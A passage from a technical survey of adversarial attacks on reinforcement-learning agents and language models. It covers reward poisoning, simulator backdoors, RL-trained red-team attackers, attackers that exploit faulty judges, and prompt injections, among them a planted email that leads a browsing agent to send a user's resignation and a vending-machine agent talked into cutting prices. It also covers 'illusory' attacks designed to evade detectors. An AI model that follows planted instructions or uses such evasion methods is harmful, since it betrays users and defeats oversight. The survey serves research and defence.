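*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to linear decision processes with linear rewards. An attacker can change each reward separately in a tabular process, but in a linear one the rewards for different actions depend on the same parameters, so making one action look worse may also make the target action look worse.

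Their test solves another optimisation problem to find linear rewards that leave the target actions' rewards unchanged and make those actions better than all others by the largest possible margin. They prove that the attack is possible exactly when this margin is positive. "Possible" means that the victim follows the target policy in almost all runs, while the total of all changes grows more slowly than the number of runs.

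They add that for tables with a limit Δ on each change, the margin is 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). This would make Δ₃ an exact threshold, which can't be right in general, because in the corridor Δ₃ is 12.35 but changes of 6.9 are enough.

The researchers tested their prediction on HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, using networks that learned linear approximations of each task. When the test classed an approximation as vulnerable, the attack got the victim to adopt the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. When it classed one as robust, the attack failed in 88% to 93%. However, repeated training on the same task produced approximations of both kinds, so a "robust" result for one approximation doesn't show that the task itself is safe, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge. They also produced their attacks by optimisation, without a transferred reward.

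### Poisoning through another agent

An attacker that can't change rewards or transitions directly may still control another agent in the victim's environment. Gleave and colleagues trained such an agent against a victim that had already finished training. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) use the agent to influence a victim that is still learning. The attacker commits to a policy ν for the agent it controls, and the victim learns its best response to ν. The attacker tries to make this response match a target policy while changing the controlled agent's usual behaviour as little as possible.

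An attacker that controls only the other agent has much less influence over the victim than one that can change the victim's rewards. Suppose the other agent chooses A or B, and the victim earns 1 for matching its choice, 0 for a mismatch and r for doing nothing. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If it could change rewards, it could raise r above 1. If it controls only the other agent, the best it can do is choose A and B equally often, which still gives the victim an average of 0.5 for guessing. The victim will therefore do nothing only if r is above 0.5. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack of this kind is possible is NP-hard.

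They propose two methods. The first requires a full model of the environment and improves the attacker's policy in small steps, solving a convex problem each time. It uses no transferred reward. The second trains neural networks for both agents in turn with PPO. The attacker's score is

λ × (target policy's return − victim's return) − cost of unusual behaviour

where both returns use the victim's reward and λ sets their importance. The victim's current policy stays fixed while the attacker updates, so each round has a constructed process with a transferred reward, as in Gleave and colleagues' games. The difference is that the attacker wants a high victim's reward in runs with the target policy and a low one in runs with the victim's current policy.

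Mohammadi and colleagues tested the second method by training new victims against the finished attackers. The target policy kept the victim at a certain distance from its goal. For large values of λ, the new victims behaved more like the target policy than victims trained against simple hand-written attackers did. In the two-dimensional version, an attacker trained against a victim with fixed random parameters did about as well, so modelling the victim's learning was not always necessary.

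### Poisoning through a simulator

Developers often train robots in simulators written by other people. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious simulator can plant a *backdoor*, which makes the victim take a chosen action whenever a particular trigger appears. The simulator never reads or changes the rewards, which the victim's developers calculate themselves.

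The attack, Daze, relies on random action being a bad strategy in almost any task. Occasionally during training, the simulator adds the trigger to what the victim sees. If the victim responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets it choose again, so obeying does not lower its return. If it responds differently, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which usually lowers its return. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random behaviour is never optimal, the best policy in the altered simulator always obeys the trigger and is otherwise optimal for the original task.

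There is no transferred reward here either. The victim's own training, with its own reward, finds the policy the attacker wants.

With Daze's trigger in 1% of training steps, victims responded to it as the attacker intended 92% of the time on HalfCheetah and 94% on Hopper. The better of two earlier attacks, which can change rewards, reached 20% and 26%. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both earlier attacks to continuous actions, which may have weakened them. On Atari games, where the earlier attacks needed no adaptation, one of them reached 100% and Daze reached between 98% and 100%. Daze hardly affected the victims' returns when the trigger was absent.

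The backdoor also worked on real robots. One robot normally waited for another to pass at a crossing, but with the trigger in view it accelerated and crashed. Rathbun and colleagues expect such attacks to be hard to detect during training, because developers often randomise a simulator's behaviour to make robots more robust. They recommend in-house or open-source simulators, whose code developers can inspect, though inspection may still miss the attack.

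## Attackers trained against language models

A language model is a program that continues a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots run on such models, as do agents that browse the web or edit files for a user. Attackers usually reach them through text, for instance by asking a chatbot questions that lead it to insult people. Developers also attack their own models to find faults before release, a practice called *red teaming*. Unlike the victims in the last section, a finished language model has fixed parameters, so the attacker can again treat it as part of the environment.

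### The conversation as the state

The state s is everything the two sides have written so far. The attacker's action b is its next message, and the victim gives the reply a with probability π(a | s, b). The next state s′ is the old conversation with b and a added at the end, so the transition probability is the probability of the reply:

p̂(s′ | s, b) = π(a | s, b)

This is the formula for a frozen opponent in a game, without the sum, because only one reply leads to any given s′.

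The attacker's goal function is a score from a *judge*, typically another model that estimates how harmful the reply is. Since s′ contains the reply, there is nothing to average over, and the transferred reward is simply the judge's score:

R̂(s, b, s′) = R̄(s, b, a)

Unlike the recurrent robots in the earlier games, a basic chatbot has no memory apart from the conversation, which it processes again before each reply. The conversation therefore contains everything that can affect the next reply, so the Markov property holds. It still holds if the developer adds hidden instructions, as long as they stay the same, because they then act like part of the victim's parameters. But long conversations hardly ever repeat, so the attacker has to generalise from similar texts, which is why it is usually a language model too.

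Many models now write out private reasoning before they reply. For example, a chatbot might pick a number in its reasoning and then answer questions about it. After the same visible conversation, the number could be 3 or 7, and the next answer depends on which it is. The process is still Markov, because the conversation records everything the attacker did and saw, which determines how likely each answer is. But the victim looks more random to this attacker than to one that can read the reasoning, so the best attack may be weaker. Tools whose results the attacker can't see have the same effect. If the judge scores a hidden action, such as sending a file, the transferred reward is again an average over what the victim may have done.

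Memory that persists across conversations can break the Markov property. If the victim keeps notes but the attacker's record restarts with each conversation, the same opening message may get different replies depending on earlier conversations missing from the record. The attacker must then include those conversations in its state, or train against a copy of the victim that it resets after every attempt. A website that changes between attempts causes the same problem.

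### A classifier as the source of the reward

An early attacker of this kind comes from Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The victim was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was also based on Gopher. It asked a single question per conversation, so the constructed process had only one step. The judge was a smaller model that gave a probability r that the reply was offensive, and the attacker's reward was

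−log(1 − r)

This reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. A message without a question mark got −3.

Before any training, Perez and colleagues' attacker generated half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew offensive replies. They trained the attacker to imitate the successful questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They penalized it for drifting away from the model it started as, to keep it from repeating one successful question.

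A common form of this penalty makes the attacker maximise

E[R̂] − β D(ν ‖ ν₀)

where ν₀ is the starting model, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single message, the best attacker has a simple form:

ν(b) ∝ ν₀(b) exp(R̂(b) / β)

Here R̂(b) is the average reward for message b. If one message's average reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7 when β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore keeps the starting model's variety and many of its failures, while a weak one concentrates the attacker on a few messages.

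Perez and colleagues saw this trade-off. With the weakest penalty they tested, the victim gave offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers.

They also generated conversations of up to eight messages per side, in which the attacker saw the whole history. Offensive replies tended to become more common as these conversations went on. The attackers in this test followed written instructions or examples and were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show how well a trained attacker would plan over several messages.

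### Rewards for variety

Once an attacker has found one question that reliably works, it earns no more reward by finding others. As with imitation, under a fixed reward a varied attacker can at best tie with the best repetitive one, so developers who want to find many different faults have to change the reward.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added two rewards for novelty and a bonus for randomness. The first novelty reward is higher when a message shares fewer word sequences with the attacker's previous messages. The second compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence, so rewording an old question earns little. Changing only the strength of the drift penalty never matched this method in both success and variety.

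The novelty rewards depend on every message the attacker has produced during training. A question that gets a high reward early in training will get a lower one later, even if the victim gives the same reply. The reward is therefore no longer a fixed function of the conversation, just as the discriminator's reward changed during imitation.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, put the earlier attempts into the attacker's state instead. Their attacker makes several attempts at the same goal and sees its own previous attempts and whether they worked. From the second attempt on, part of its reward is

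1 − the greatest similarity to any earlier attempt

Because the state contains the attempts, this reward can be computed directly from the state and the new message. One version first removes the part of each embedding that describes the goal, so the attacker has to vary its style or tactics.

Beutel and colleagues also have a language model write a separate goal for each attack, and a yes-or-no question for the judge to answer about each goal. They multiply the rewards for success, variety and the other aims, so an attacker can't make up for a complete lack of variety with a high success rate.

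The table shows results for attackers that tried to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe replies. The variety scores measure how much the attacks differed, and higher scores are better.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed but not trained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
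| Trained with individual goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Individual goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Individual goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates in the table come from a general moderation model, which doesn't check whether the attack achieved its own goal. When judged by the stricter standard of achieving that goal, the attackers with individual goals succeeded in 15% of cases with single attempts and 3% with several. Their reward for success was the average of the two judges' scores, and they mostly scored well on the moderation model and ignored the goal.

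### Attacks on the judge

A reward-minimising attack on a robot uses the robot's actual reward. When a judge scores an attack on a language model, it only estimates whether the reply is harmful, so the attacker gets as much reward when the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one as when it finds a real fault in the victim.

This problem gets worse as victims give fewer harmful replies. Suppose a victim gives a harmful reply to one question in a thousand, and the judge catches all of these but also flags 1% of harmless replies. Only about one in eleven flagged replies is harmful. An attacker that learns from these flags will mostly learn to elicit harmless replies that the judge flags by mistake.

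*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that attackers trained with several methods, including one with a novelty reward, exploited a hate-speech classifier when the victims had been through safety training. The researchers switched to a different judge for these victims.

The results of Hong and colleagues may contain similar errors. They report 196 questions that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2, a chatbot that had given none in its developer's tests. But the four examples in the main text are odd or dismissive rather than abusive. In one, the chatbot politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the judge gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic.

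One remedy is to score the attacker on something a program can check from the record. In *David vs. Goliath*, Kachman (2026) trained an attacker with no tools of its own to talk an agent into using its tools in a forbidden way. On the hardest tasks, the attacker succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. It also succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, without further training. Even with a reliable score, the attacks still lacked variety and tended to converge on short, instruction-like patterns.

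Even a program can check the wrong thing. In one example from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the victim's instructions forbid special symbols, the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counts the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. *GPT-Red* reports that its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases.

### Training attacker and victim together

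If the victim also learns, an attack that works now may stop working, which gives the attacker a reason to look for new ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model in both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the victim, it replies. Neither role can see the other's reasoning. The victim loses if it helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so it can't win by refusing everything.

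Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified, zero-sum version of this game. At a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, the victim's reply to any message scores at least zero, which they count as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The victim could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. No message can lead to a negative score either, because the attacker would send that message every time and push the average below zero.

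If the victim chooses its replies at random, this argument only covers the average score for each message, so an occasional harmful reply is still possible. The guarantee also depends on the judge, because a harmful reply with a good score counts as safe. And training may never reach an equilibrium.

An attacker trained against a fixed victim used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the attacker and victim were trained together, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks. Joint training also improved the victims. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of one collection of attacks fell from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% for a victim trained on fixed attacks. An automated attacker that plans over several messages still succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%. Liu and colleagues used different judges for some of these tests than for training, so the gains are unlikely to come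 only from exploiting one judge.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) doesn't treat the game as zero-sum, arguing that the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. For example, a victim that answers every message with nonsense defeats the attacker but is no use to anyone. The method trains separate models with separate rewards. Its judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one, which is easier when there is no clear scale.

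*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies joint training to agents that use tools over many steps. The attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and what the agent observes. The victim's reward combines safety with usefulness, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's average reward. The attacker could therefore, in principle, earn a reward by writing an impossible task, without causing any unsafe action.

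When the attacker and victim learn at the same time, the attacker's transition probabilities keep changing. *MAGIC* (2026) instead trains them in turn, as in the alternating training of robots, freezing the attacker while the victim learns and then updating the attacker.

### Planted instructions and delayed rewards

An agent that browses the web reads text that its user didn't write. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, hoping the agent will follow them. The attacker acts once, and the agent may then take dozens of steps before the attack succeeds or fails.

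Developers have started to train attackers against their own agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that targets the agent in the company's web browser. Before the attacker commits to an injection, it can send drafts to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns the agent's actions and its reasoning. Outsiders can't see that reasoning. In one example, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the attacks to train a more robust agent, but the post gives no success rates.

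In this constructed process, the attacker's state consists of the task and the record of its trials. Its actions are to test a draft or submit a final version, and only a submission can earn a reward. The reward is *sparse* because most attempts earn nothing. At the 1.7% success rate of Kachman's baseline, 20 independent attempts would all fail about 71% of the time, leaving the attacker with no success to learn from. The simulator helps because the attacker can still see from a failed trial how far the victim got and why it stopped. Many of these projects also start with an attacker that has already learned from examples, as Perez and colleagues did.

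OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, uses the same kind of trial runs on a much larger scale. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of the company's recent main models. According to Wallace and colleagues, each round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a victim and a place for the planted text, such as one search result or one file.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the victim and submits a final version. The victim's responses to the drafts don't carry over.
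3. Automatic checks reject submissions that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. These get a reward of zero.
4. The victim continues its task with the planted text in place. The attacker gets a reward if its goal is achieved, and the victim gets one for resisting and completing the original task.
5. Both models update.

The third step does the same job as the perturbation set, since it limits the attacker to changes that are possible in practice.

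With only one victim, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many victims with different weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen victims, successful attacks on one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each victim's particular faults. Variety matters for the victim's training as well. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may hide repeats of the same attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

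According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker model GPT-Red found successful attacks on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this lead comes from testing its drafts, because GPT-5.5, an attacker without GPT-Red's training, also did much better when it could test its own. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and achieved its two other goals.

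OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the new model succeeded. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's message. OpenAI found no loss of general ability. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks.

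GPT-5.6's lowest failure rates were measured against GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied the training data. GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during the tests, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. New attackers beat the repaired Go programs, so a comparable test of GPT-5.6 would continue GPT-Red's training against the finished model, with that model's weights frozen.

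## What the constructions share and what they assume

The attacks in the earlier sections all fix how the victim responds, so only the attacker makes choices. The table shows the decision process each attacker faces.

| Attack | Attacker chooses | Attacker's state | Attacker's reward | Access to the victim | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent in a game | Its own moves | State of the game | Result of the game | Black-box | Frozen |
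| False observations | The reading ŝ | True state s | Victim's reward, sign reversed | Runs the victim, sees its rewards | Frozen |
| Director and actor | A direction of error | True state s | Victim's reward, sign reversed | White-box | Frozen |
| Four kinds of interference | State, observation, action, reward | Everything so far in the current step | A score g(s, a, r) | Black-box | Frozen |
| Imitation of a target | The reading ŝ | True state s | −log d, from a discriminator | Black-box or no-box | Frozen |
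| Reward poisoning | A change δ to the reward | Latest transition and the victim's Q-table | −L(Q), closeness to the target policy | Reads the Q-table | Learning by a fixed rule |
| Messages to a language model | The next message | The conversation | A judge's score | Black-box | Frozen |

In every row, the attacker's state and choice determine the probabilities of its next state, so standard reinforcement learning applies.

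The construction in the second row requires slightly more than black-box access. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) assumes that a black-box attacker doesn't know the victim's training rewards, because a deployed victim runs only its policy network, which doesn't use them. An attacker without these rewards needs its own goal function, based on what it can observe.

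Sometimes the attacker observes too little to score each step. The attackers in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) see only part of the environment and learn how the victim's mission went only at the end. A recurrent network trained on the final score for the whole run estimates a reward for each step from these partial observations. As with a language model's judge, the attacker may exploit errors in the estimate.

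### A victim whose rule does not change

The transition probabilities p̂ depend on the victim's policy π. If π changes after the attacker has trained, the attacker will face a different process from the one it trained in.

The attacker can easily account for some changes in the victim by adding information to its own state. If a robot drives more slowly at night, the attacker can add the time of day. If the victim is learning, the attacker can add what the victim has learned so far, as in the sixth row. But if the developers replace the victim with a new version, as KataGo's did, the attacker has to retrain or hope that its attack still works.

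An attacker may also not know which of several victims it will meet. The victim's identity is then a hidden part of the state, which the attacker has to infer from the victim's behavior.

A victim can also change its behaviour without changing its rule. For example, a robot might stop and call for help after three strange readings in a row. It always responds the same way to the same sequence of readings, so it is still frozen, but it has a memory.

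### Victims with memory

Suppose the delivery robot is more cautious than before. The first time it reads cell 4 it waits, and it puts the parcel down only if the next reading is also 4. The attacker has steered it into cell 5, by the stairwell, and shows it cell 4, so the robot waits. The attacker shows it cell 4 again, and the robot puts the parcel down. The true cell and the reading were the same both times but the results differed, so the true cell is no longer enough to predict what follows.

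The repair is to add the victim's memory, h, to the attacker's state. If each reading changes the memory to h′ = f(h, ŝ), and the victim then acts with probability π(a | h′), the transition probabilities are

p̂(s′, h′ | s, h, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | h′) p(s′ | s, a)

Any other value of h′ has probability zero. The cautious robot needs to store only its last reading, so the number of possible attacker states grows from 5 to 25. If the robot stored three readings, there would be 625.

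McMahan and colleagues extend their meta-MDP in the same way. The victim's memory stores the false observation and the false reward, because those are what the victim received. But if the attacker replaces the victim's action, the memory stores the action the victim originally chose.

Reading a neural network's memory requires white-box access. An attacker without it can instead record the readings shown to the victim. If the victim's memory always starts the same and depends only on the readings, this record determines h. The record keeps growing, so in practice the attacker needs a memory of its own to summarise it. When Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked victims with LSTM networks, they gave the attackers LSTM networks too. If the victim's memory also depends on something the attacker never sees, such as a random number or a private sensor, the attacker faces a partially observable process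 and can only estimate h.

Against a frozen victim without memory, an attacker gains nothing from remembering the past, because an optimal attack can depend on the current true state alone. Memory can matter when both sides adapt, and Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a two-decision game in which it does. The victim first chooses between two actions, which affect the state it reaches next. The attacker then reports either that state or one particular neighbour, and the victim makes a final choice. The victim can secure an average of 0.25 if neither side can use the past, but it gets 0 if both can, because the attacker can then adapt its false reports to the victim's first choice.

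Memory can also favour the victim. In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, the victim's value was 0.857 without an attacker. With an attacker, it was about 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, because the victim could then detect some of the false observations. Kaplowitz and colleagues first had to make the starting position uncertain, because in the standard game the victim could play optimally with a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen, so false observations had no effect.

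### Goals that depend on the past

The attacker's return is a discounted sum of scores for single transitions, and some simple goals don't have this form. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to visit room A and then room B. The transition into room B should earn a score only if the victim has already been in room A, which the current state may not show. An extra bit in the state can record the visit by switching from 0 to 1 when the victim enters room A, but it doubles the number of states.

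A limit on the whole attack can be handled similarly. If an attacker may falsify at most three observations per run, its state must include how many falsifications it has left (3, 2, 1 or 0). In a world with 20 states, the attacker's own process therefore has 80 states. Once it has no falsifications left, the perturbation set contains only the true state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that there are tasks that no reward for single transitions can express.

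One of their examples resembles the logical "exclusive or". Suppose a robot passes two junctions in every run, and the attacker wants it to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Each turn at each junction has its own score. If left-right and right-left both earn the highest possible total, T, the four scores add up to 2T. Left-left and right-right together use the same four scores, so they also add up to 2T. Neither can exceed T, so both must equal T, and the robot scores just as well by turning the same way twice. If the attacker's state records the first turn, the attacker can reward a second turn that differs from it.

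Another example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. No reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. An attacker could choose one direction and reward only that, but the victim might be easier to steer in one of the other three.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for whether a suitable reward exists in a finite environment. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them by one action, and solves a linear program that either finds a reward separating the two groups or establishes that none exists. In their experiments, inexpressible tasks occurred in small random environments, not just in contrived examples. Some tasks failed the test under almost all settings, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

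Goals that concern risk are also difficult. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines them as one of three classes of task. For example, an attacker might want to make the victim's worst 5% of runs as bad as possible. Suppose one attack reduces the victim's return by 10 in every run, and another reduces it by 100 in one run out of 20 and has no effect in the rest. The first causes a larger average loss, 10 compared with 5, but the second causes a larger loss in the worst 5% of runs, 100 compared with 10.

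An attacker that maximises its average return would choose the wrong attack here. It can do better if its state includes the victim's total loss so far and its reward, given at the end of the run, is the amount by which that loss exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on the attacker's policy, so the attacker has to adjust the two together. The imitation attack had a similar problem, because its reward also depended on the attacker's policy.

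### Attacks that must stay undetected

A perturbation set lists what the attacker may do in each state. Many attackers also need to avoid detection over a whole run, and whether the construction can accommodate this depends on the detector.

The simplest case is a known detector. A common type of detector gives each observation an anomaly score, keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level, and raises an alarm when the total is too high. The running total is another part of the victim's memory. If the attacker adds it to its own state, along with the recent observations that the anomaly score depends on, it can learn to stay below the alarm level.

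Another possibility is that the victim's operators watch only its reward. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack teams of agents that must obey safety limits. The goal is to cause as many safety violations as possible while reducing the team's expected task reward by no more than a fixed amount. The attack uses the victims' value estimates to choose harmful actions, then looks for small perturbations that produce them. An attacker could instead be trained on a score that combines violations with the task reward, using an adjustable weight to enforce the limit on lost reward. This is possible because both quantities are discounted sums.

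An attack can preserve the reward and still show the victim observations that aren't believable. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* requires that each false observation could have followed from what the victim has already seen. An attacker can check this at every step if its state includes the victim's recent observations. However, a believable sequence may still be far from the true states, which could reveal the attack if the victim has other information about them.

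Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, consider the hardest case, an ideal detector that knows how often every possible history should occur. Let P be the probabilities of the victim's histories of observations and actions without an attack, and let P_ν be the probabilities when attacker ν is present. An *ε-illusory attack* minimises the victim's return subject to

D(P ‖ P_ν) ≤ ε

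where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If ε is zero, the attack is a *perfect illusory attack*, and no statistical test of the histories can detect it. If ε is positive, an attack may escape notice in one run but not in many, because the divergences of independent runs add up.

Their example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees one observation and makes one choice. The attacker always lies in the first state and lies half the time in the second:

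| True state | Victim sees "first" | Victim sees "second" |
|---|---|---|
| First (1/3) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second (2/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The totals are the same as without an attack, so the victim can't detect the attack. Its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6. An attacker that always lied would reduce the return to 0, but the victim would then see "first" twice as often as it should.

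No perturbation set can express this limit, because whether a false reading is undetectable depends on what the attacker would have done in other states. Lying half the time in the second state is undetectable only because the attacker always lies in the first. If it told the truth there, the victim would see "first" in two thirds of runs instead of one third. The attacker also has to choose at random, whereas an ordinary constructed process always has an optimal attacker that is deterministic.

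Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that the limit on D can't be written as a discounted sum of costs for single transitions. The attacker's state must include the victim's whole history, because an ideal detector uses all of it, but even that isn't enough. For small problems, other methods can find the best undetectable attack. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025), for example, uses a linear program for attacks on actions. In some processes, the attacker can reduce the average reward even if the detector observes infinitely many states, and it can do more harm if the detector has only finitely many observations.

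For larger problems, Franzmeyer and colleagues train the attacker to minimise

victim's return + λ(D − ε)

and raise the weight λ whenever D is above ε. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the second term, which would encourage attacks that are easy to detect.) Calculating D is difficult, so the experiments use a substitute. They measure how far each false observation is from the one that the laws of motion predict, given the previous false observation and the victim's action. This is a cost for a single step, so for a fixed λ the simplified problem fits the ordinary construction with a slightly larger state. But it no longer guarantees that D stays below ε. The version of the attack that *CIVA* tests on agents with image inputs makes a similar simplification and penalises each image for differing from a predicted one.

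The perfect attacks in the experiments involve no training. The attacker replaces the first observation with its mirror image, which is equally likely in these tasks. It then simulates how the environment would respond to the victim's actions from that mirrored starting point, and shows the victim the simulated observations. The attacker must know the environment's dynamics and be able to replace the victim's observations completely.

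The table compares both attacks with an ordinary trained attacker. Each cell gives the victim's average return, then the percentage of runs that a detector flagged. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the detector on normal runs and set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of them.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary trained attacker | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 4% | −1,205 / 3% |
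| CartPole | 500 / 3% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 4% | 30 / 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 3% |
| Hopper | 958 / 3% | −762 / 96% | −261 / 2% | 679 / 3% |

Avoiding detection made the attacks weaker, but most still ruined the victim's performance. The exception is the perfect attack on Hopper, though a stronger undetectable attack may exist. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to this detector's sensitivity, so the low detection rates of the ε-illusory attacks are specific to it. A detector trained on examples of such attacks might catch more of them.

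Ten people also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. They called 34% of the normal videos suspicious, 32% of those with an ε-illusory attack, and 81% of those with an ordinary trained attacker. With so few participants, a moderate difference between the first two rates could easily have gone undetected.

### Practice against the victim or a copy

A trained attacker has to fail many times before it succeeds. Gleave and colleagues' attackers trained for 20 million time steps, the reward-poisoning attacker for five million, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' attackers for four million. Russo and Proutiere's Pong attacker, which used a simplified view of the game, needed only 500 games.

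On a real robot that makes 20 decisions per second, four million steps would take more than two days, and 20 million would take almost 12. The robot would also fail for much of that time, and its owner would probably notice. Attackers therefore usually need a simulator and a copy of the victim.

If the copy is exact and the simulator is accurate, the attack works equally well on the real victim. If the copy is inexact, the attacker's return can change by at most the earlier bound, 2δM/(1 − γ)², where δ now measures how far the copy's action probabilities are from the real victim's. This bound is usually too loose to be useful, so attackers have to test whether an attack transfers, and the results vary. The attacker that beat KataGo almost every time won only a few percent of its games against other strong Go programs.

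### What a failed attack shows

Calculating the best attack exactly leads to a different conclusion about safety than learning an attack does. In the corridor, the calculated attack reduces the robot's return to −39.2, and no attacker with the same limit can reduce it further. A developer who tested the robot only against a learned attacker that made it drop the parcel in cell 3, for a return of −5.5, would greatly underestimate the danger.

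As in the two-player games, the damage a trained attacker does is only a lower bound on the possible damage. An attack may fail because the victim is robust, or because the attacker used the wrong learning rate, stopped training too early, or never found a good attack.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested one HalfCheetah victim, trained with PPO and a memory, against six kinds of attack:

| Attack | Victim's return |
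|---|---|
| None | 5,609 |
| Random noise | 5,395 |
| Largest action change | 4,768 |
| Gradient of a value estimate | 4,294 |
| Perturbations computed on an imitation of the victim | 4,088 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2,899 |
| Trained attacker | −886 |

Without the last test, the victim would have seemed to keep at least half its return under attack.

Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each victim and reported the best, but Robust Sarsa still did more damage on average against 5 of their 28 victims. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Where the differences are real, the trained attackers must have missed the best attack, because both methods had the same perturbation limits.

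A guarantee requires a lower bound on the victim's return that holds whatever the attacker does. The solver that Kaplowitz and colleagues use provides one by tightening upper and lower bounds on the victim's value. In Freeway, it stopped with bounds of 0.81658 and 0.81686, so the policy it finds for the victim is almost as good as possible against every permitted attack. The method doesn't scale well. On random test games, every two extra planning steps made it 20 to 30 times slower. A game with ten steps and 3.1 million states took about 37 minutes and 8.6 gigabytes of memory.

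Developers of larger systems have to rely on testing. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, present an open-source tool that can apply many kinds of test to a trained policy. It wraps the two functions that most simulators share, one that starts a run and one that carries out a step, so that a tester can change the starting conditions, the observations or the physics and record what happens. The paper describes three main approaches:

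- *Search-based testing* looks for starting conditions that make the policy fail, such as a spaceship that has to land with very little fuel.
- *Metamorphic testing* checks how behaviour should change when conditions do. If gravity doubles, for instance, the spaceship should use more thrust.
- *Adversarial testing* gives the policy misleading observations, such as a false altitude.

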